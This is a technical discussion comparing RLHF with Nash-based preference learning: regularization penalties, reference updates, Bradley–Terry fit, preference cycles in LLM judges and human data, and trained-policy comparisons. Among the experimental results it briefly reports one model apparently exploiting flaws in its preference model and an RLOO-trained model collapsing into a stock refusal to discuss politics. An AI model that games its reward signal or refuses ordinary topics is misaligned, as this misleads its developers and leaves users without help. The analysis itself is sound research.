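Ezgi Korkmaz's work is more favorable to the Nash policy, also called the von Neumann winner. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that regularization improves the von Neumann winner's axiomatic properties. The Borda rule still fails key axioms when regularized. The paper presents these results as a principled argument for methods that correspond to the von Neumann winner. It appears to be the same work as *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences*, which Korkmaz presented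 at ICML and which Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) cite in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*.

Holliday and colleagues' results partly support this, since a strong enough penalty restores monotonicity. But the involvement axioms and independence from the order of training fail at every τ. Which method is better depends on which axioms one considers essential, and a Borda-style rule does best on all three of their axioms.

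Which axioms hold also depends on the form of the penalty. Ma and colleagues compare AI agents, such as several language models that could answer the same prompt. They compute a regularized equilibrium over the agents and call every agent with positive probability a winner. A KL penalty would make every agent a winner by giving each one positive probability, so Ma and colleagues suggest a squared penalty instead. In the notation used here, it subtracts (λ/2) times the sum of π(y)² over all y from a player's payoff.

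With this penalty, "always W" can be an exact equilibrium. If a player moves a small probability ε from W to a rival, the win rate falls by at least δ·ε and the penalty falls by about λ·ε. The move doesn't benefit the player if λ ≤ δ, so the Condorcet winner then gets probability 1. With a KL penalty, "always W" can't be an equilibrium because, as shown earlier, moving a small enough probability always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the win rate.

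A developer could also penalize the squared distance from μ, and a Condorcet winner would still get probability 1 once λ was small enough, even if μ almost never produced it. But this penalty is about the same for moving probability to a rare, well-written reply as for moving it to a rare string of gibberish. The KL penalty is useful because it becomes very large when the policy produces text the reference model would never write.

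Some rules deliberately give the winner a probability below one. Kim and colleagues add a softmax parameter to their population-proportional rule that shifts it gradually from proportional representation toward choosing the Condorcet winner. In NLHF, the parameter τ instead shifts the policy between the reference model and the winner, and the reference model's probabilities need not reflect what any group of raters wants.

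### Updating the reference policy

Defenders of NLHF can reply that the penalty need not pull the policy toward the original model forever. After one round of training, the developer can make the trained policy the new reference and train again at the same τ. Magnetic Preference Optimization and COMAL, two methods from 2024, work this way, and both come with proofs that they converge to the unregularized Nash policy. Tiapkin and colleagues' *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the regularized game around any reference policy, not only the original model.

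For a Condorcet winner, convergence follows from the bound on the odds. Each round multiplies W's odds by at least e^(δ/τ), so k rounds multiply them by at least e^(kδ/τ). A response that starts at e^(−50) and has a margin of 0.1 is sure to reach 90 percent within 53 rounds at τ = 0.1, or within 5 rounds at τ = 0.008.

With cycles the argument is only slightly longer. Let ν be any unregularized Nash policy, and let one round take the policy from π_k to π_(k+1). The equilibrium condition says that ln(π_(k+1)(y)/π_k(y)) equals P(y ≻ π_(k+1))/τ up to a constant. Since ν wins at least half the time against π_(k+1), the average of this logarithm under ν is at least its average under π_(k+1). Written out, this is

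KL(ν, π_k) − KL(ν, π_(k+1)) ≥ KL(π_(k+1), π_k).

So each round brings the policy closer to every unregularized Nash policy, unless the round changes nothing.

With the five raters, a uniform starting policy and τ = 0.5, the first round gives X a probability of 0.396 and Z 0.390. Z leads from the second round on, reaching 0.81 after ten rounds and passing 0.90 at the fourteenth. A single round at τ = 0.05 gives Z 0.83, so ten rounds have a similar, but not identical, effect to one round with a tenth of the penalty.

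In RLHF with a fixed reward, repeatedly updating the reference is equivalent to lowering β. The tilts add up, so ten rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/10. Repeated updates therefore take RLHF all the way to the top-reward response, which is X in this example. They strengthen whatever each method already favors and do not make the two methods' policies coincide.

A practical reason to prefer several rounds at a larger τ to one round at a very small τ is that they can require fewer updates. Munos and colleagues' convergence bound gives 1.25 million updates for one round at τ = 0.008 and 12,500 at τ = 0.08. Ten rounds at the larger value would take 125,000 updates, one tenth as many, although errors could accumulate across rounds.

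Vojnović's November 2026 paper studies a setting in which both the reference and the opponent can change. Agents in a network, each with its own preferences, update their policies in rounds, and each agent observes some of the others. The reference and the opponent can each be either the agent's own fixed starting policy or an average of the policies it currently observes.

If the references stay fixed, the agents generally keep different policies, and each continues to give every response some probability. If the references move, the agents converge, and what they converge on depends on the opponent. In one example, a central agent with a quarter of the influence prefers one response by a reward gap of 6, and two others prefer another response by a gap of 1. With a fixed opponent, the rule adds up rewards weighted by influence, and the central agent's favorite wins by 1.5 to 0.75. With a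 moving opponent, only the win probabilities count, measured by how far they exceed one half. The central agent's near-certain preference is then worth at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, less than the 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 of the others, so their favorite wins.

Vojnović's agents respond to the policies of the previous round, whereas the methods above solve the whole regularized game before they move the reference, so his guarantee is weaker. With a moving reference and opponent, the network's policy averaged over many rounds is close to an unregularized Nash policy, but there may be no round in which any agent has such a policy. If the influence-weighted preferences have a Condorcet winner, agents that start close enough to it converge to it. If those preferences have neither ties nor a Condorcet winner, the agents move away from every policy that always gives the same response.

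Moving the reference recovers the majority's winner but removes the penalty's limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. In a single round, π* can't lose to an opponent that plays μ once the penalty is counted, which implies KL(π*, μ) ≤ 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1, the policy stays within a divergence of 5 from the original model. After many rounds, this limit no longer applies. For example, a policy that always gives a response with original probability e^(−50) has a divergence of 50. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that estimates are unreliable far from the reference policy and that it is valuable to stay near a safe model. Both reasons still apply when the developer changes the reference.

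Small errors also matter more. In the earlier example of a tie between A and D estimated as 0.501, one round at τ = 0.1 changes the odds by 1 percent, but enough rounds lead to "always A". As the policy approaches the unregularized solution, the violations of monotonicity can also return, even if τ is above 1/8 in every round. The developer can limit these effects by stopping after a few rounds, but then has to tune the number of rounds. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy before each round would keep the estimates accurate for the responses it now tends to produce, but the model could still move far from any that the developer has already tested.

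## How well Bradley–Terry fits real preference data

Real comparisons can depart from the Bradley–Terry model in three ways, and each affects the RLHF and Nash policies differently.

In the mildest case of misfit, the majorities are consistent but the log-odds aren't additive. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 75 percent prefer A to C. Bradley–Terry would require 84 percent for the last pair. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and the Nash method both still choose A. With a KL penalty, how RLHF shifts the policy away from the reference policy depends on which responses the developer sampled, while the Nash shift depends on the actual preference probabilities.

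A more serious failure occurs when the fitted reward ranks another response above the Condorcet winner, as with the five raters. The RLHF policy then shifts toward that response, while the unregularized Nash policy still picks the Condorcet winner. If a preference cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, the Nash policy becomes a mixture of responses, while RLHF without a penalty still picks one.

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) helps distinguish the mild case from the serious ones. Under SST, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two majorities. Preferences generated by a single reward through an increasing link function always satisfy SST.

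If SST holds, a Condorcet winner W does at least as well as any rival y against every opponent z. When y beats z, SST makes P(W ≻ z) at least as large as P(y ≻ z). When y doesn't beat z, P(y ≻ z) is at most 1/2 and P(W ≻ z) is at least 1/2. W therefore has the highest average win rate against any mix of sampled responses, and a Bradley–Terry fit with a separate reward for each response ranks it first. RLHF can miss the Condorcet winner only if SST fails. SST fails for the five raters because Z beats X and all five prefer X to Y, yet Z beats Y by only three votes to two.

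### How many cycles chance produces

As with the Luce model, a small panel's majority votes can form a cycle even when the population's preferences do not. The table shows how often this happens when the panel votes on each pair of three responses that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with equal reward gaps between neighbors.

| Votes per pair | Neighbors preferred 60 percent of the time | Neighbors preferred 80 percent of the time |
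|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 8% |
| 3 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 7% | below 0.1% |
| 101 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Flipping a fair coin for each pair makes 25 percent of response triples cyclic. Even with 17 votes, about the average in CoVal, near-ties produce a noticeable number of false cycles.

A cycle rate therefore counts against the Bradley–Terry model only if it exceeds the rate in choices simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' preferences among films, compares the observed share of cyclic triples with this baseline and with a coin-flip baseline. Both baselines use the same pairs and number of comparisons as the observed data.

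### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, and many recent measurements of intransitivity concern these judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models compare long answers to questions and took the majority of three runs for each pair. The judgments formed cycles in 4.7 percent of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reported 10.8 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in an earlier test on the public datasets UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

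Chance could produce any of these rates when each pair gets one vote. Jahan and colleagues also exclude some triples in which one answer beats both others, which raises their percentages. Their section on transitivity gives neither the number of triples nor a noise baseline.

The three judges agreed with human choices 68 to 69 percent of the time, although their cycle rates differed by a factor of three. The cycles therefore probably reflect the judges more than human preferences. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 by almost two percentage points but barely affected GPT-4o, so sensitivity to position may explain some of the difference in cycle rates. Rewording the instructions seems to help little, since *ELSPR* (2025) describes the gains from six prompt templates in earlier work as limited.

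Near-ties make simple counts of non-transitive preferences harder to interpret. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) considers a judge that always prefers A to B and B to C. The usual count treats a 49 percent chance that A beats C the same as a zero percent chance, so the study also measures the size of each violation. But the unregularized Nash policy can change sharply around a near-tie. If A beats C 51 percent of the time, the policy always gives A. At 49 percent, it gives A and C about half the time each, even though C always loses to B.

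Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise could explain such inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models to compare all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person whom a runaway car should hit. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with repeated samples.

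Chawla and colleagues found that the average shortfall from SST was significantly larger, in nearly all cases, than in choices simulated from a single ordering with a flexible link function. When they held the wording and order fixed, they found significant violations for every model and task. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, produced a cycle when choosing whom to sacrifice. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

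Noise around one ordering therefore cannot explain these models' choices. But a test with this many comparisons can detect small violations, and SST can be violated without a cycle. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 5.7 percent of triples violated SST. Among triples that included Denver, 13.8 percent did, because the model's answers mixed orderings that placed Denver 3rd with one that placed it 41st. Questions about population have correct answers, so this inconsistency reflects confusion about facts rather than competing values.

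Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, report a much higher rate, with at least one cycle among 20 responses for 57 percent of prompts. They derived preferences from five reward models trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The probability that one response beats another was the share of models that scored the first higher.

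This amounts to a panel of only five voters. The reward models were also inaccurate, matching the human scores on only 59 to 78 percent of validation pairs, so some of their disagreement was probably error. A third of prompts had one to nine cycles, while the 2.5 percent with a thousand or more accounted for nearly all of the roughly 19 million cycles. Even when there is a cycle among the 20 responses, one response may still beat all the others.

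### Human raters

Large collections of human choices are often poorly suited to measuring cycles. Jahan and colleagues' dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, but nearly all come from SHP-2, which infers them from forum votes. SHP-2 treats one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these preferences cannot form a cycle, even if the individual voters' preferences do.

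Better evidence that a single reward hides disagreement among people comes from Chawla and colleagues' analysis of human votes in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The votes fit a mixture of three orderings. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 percent, favors sparing doctors and executives over them, and the third, with 15 percent, follows neither pattern. Chawla and colleagues caution that they have not independently validated these groups and that correlated noise could look like a mixture.

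Averaging over such groups violates Bradley–Terry but does not necessarily create a cycle. If 59 percent of raters shared one ranking and followed it without error, the majority preference on every pair of responses would match that ranking. As with the five raters, the main risk is then that the fitted reward ranks the wrong response first.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found a similar pattern on LMArena, a website where users vote between answers from two models. They grouped votes by the language of the prompt. For the five most divisive pairs of models, two random groups disagreed 42 to 47 percent of the time about which model was better. Yet with all votes pooled, the maximal lottery put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

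The pooled votes therefore showed no sign of a cycle among the top models. But they compare models across many prompts, and averaging over prompts can hide cycles among answers to a single prompt. Sampling noise also affects the result. The maximal lottery's win rate was about six percentage points lower on held-out votes than on the votes used to compute the lottery.

### Predicting held-out comparisons

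If cycles were common, a preference model that takes both responses as input together should predict human choices better than a Bradley–Terry reward model. Munos and colleagues trained both kinds of model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons of summaries. On test comparisons with high-confidence labels, the preference model was about 78 percent accurate and the reward model 76 percent.

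We can calculate how much of this gap cycles could explain. When every rater has a consistent ranking, the majorities in an evenly balanced three-way cycle cannot exceed 2/3, so a perfect preference model predicts at most 2/3 of the individual votes. Any reward function must get at least one of the three pairs wrong, which limits it to 5/9, or 11 percentage points less. If a tenth of all comparisons belonged to such cycles, the overall gap would be 1.1 points. A two-point gap would require 18 percent of comparisons to belong to them, which seems high for a test set of clear preferences. The gap may instead arise because reading two summaries side by side makes their differences easier to notice.

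More recently, Jahan and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which of two answers people preferred from the differences between the answers' scores on nine measures, such as completeness and coherence. This is in effect a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the nine scores. It predicted 68.3 percent of held-out human choices correctly, compared with 69.4 percent for GPT-4o, which read both answers, and 66.4 percent for a smaller language model fine-tuned on the same training data. A one-point difference is within sampling error for a test of this size. However, GPT-4o had no training on these comparisons, so a specialized preference model might do better.

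The mildest failure also doesn't show up in accuracy, because a prediction counts as correct whenever it is on the right side of 1/2. Chawla and colleagues instead measured squared error on held-out pairs. A mixture of up to five orderings matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

In 8 of the 29 fits, including three of the four for Gemma 4 31B, one ordering received essentially all the weight. Even these fits allow for some purely random choices, but those cause only the mildest failure, as the indifferent raters did in the earlier example.

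### Comparing the trained policies

Munos and colleagues' 2023 experiment illustrates how hard it is to compare the two methods. They trained summarization models for 10,000 steps from the same starting model and had a larger model, PaLM 2, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each matchup. The best Nash-MD model beat the RLHF baseline in 59.8 percent of pairs, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. They declined to call the comparison fair because one method used a preference model and the other a reward model. The penalties also differed.

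Some of the advantage over RLHF was specific to the preference model used in training. By that model's estimates, adjusted for the KL penalties, the best Nash-MD model beat RLHF 77 percent of the time, and a version trained purely by self-play beat RLHF 74 percent of the time. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the self-play version won only 49 percent of its comparisons with RLHF.

Another model in the experiment isolates the effect of the opponent. It was trained with the same preference model, penalty and number of steps as Nash-MD, but always against the starting model. It beat the starting model 94 percent of the time and lost to the best Nash-MD model 84 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited flaws in the preference model. It may also have had little room to improve its win rate, which levels off once the opponent is easy to beat. RLHF has no adapting opponent either,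 but its reward does not level off this way, and the RLHF model beat this one 85 percent of the time.

The results also clearly depart from Bradley–Terry in a case that involves no cycle. Against the starting model, RLHF won 99.0 percent of the time and the best Nash-MD model won 98.2 percent. From these rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that RLHF would beat Nash-MD about 64 percent of the time, but it won only 40 percent. The results also contain an apparent cycle, in which RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat a model with averaged parameters, and that model beat RLHF. But each won only about 51 percent of the time, which is well within the margin of error.

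Pásztor and colleagues' December 2025 study controls more of the training. They fine-tuned the same small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a standard RLHF algorithm. Both runs took 1,000 steps, and the search over learning rates and penalties led to the same settings for both. The five-attribute preference function that supplied the training preferences preferred Nash-MD to RLOO 60.7 percent of the time.

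This still does not separate the effect of the target from that of the training procedure, because RLOO had collapsed to a stock refusal to discuss politics. A short, simple refusal does well on verbosity and complexity, where lower scores are better. If it won on those two attributes and lost on the other three, it would score 0.40, close to RLOO's actual 0.393 against Nash-MD. A reward-maximizing policy may give only one response to each prompt, but that response should depend on the prompt. The collapse looks more like a failure of training or of the reward models than a property of the RLHF target.

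In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared more methods on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The methods included SPPO and INPO, which use self-play to approach a Nash policy, and the multiplayer method TD-MNPO, in which the policy competes against several of its earlier versions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
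| Starting model | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 |

The game-based methods all did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but SPPO did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard. A single scalar reward model supplied the preferences for TD-MNPO, so they could not contain cycles. TD-MNPO's gains must have come from something other than handling cyclic preferences, such as the way it updates the policy or the strength of its penalty.

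A cleaner test would be to compute both target policies for a small set of responses and ask new raters to compare the two policies. Holliday and colleagues computed both targets on CoVal but did not test which one people prefer.
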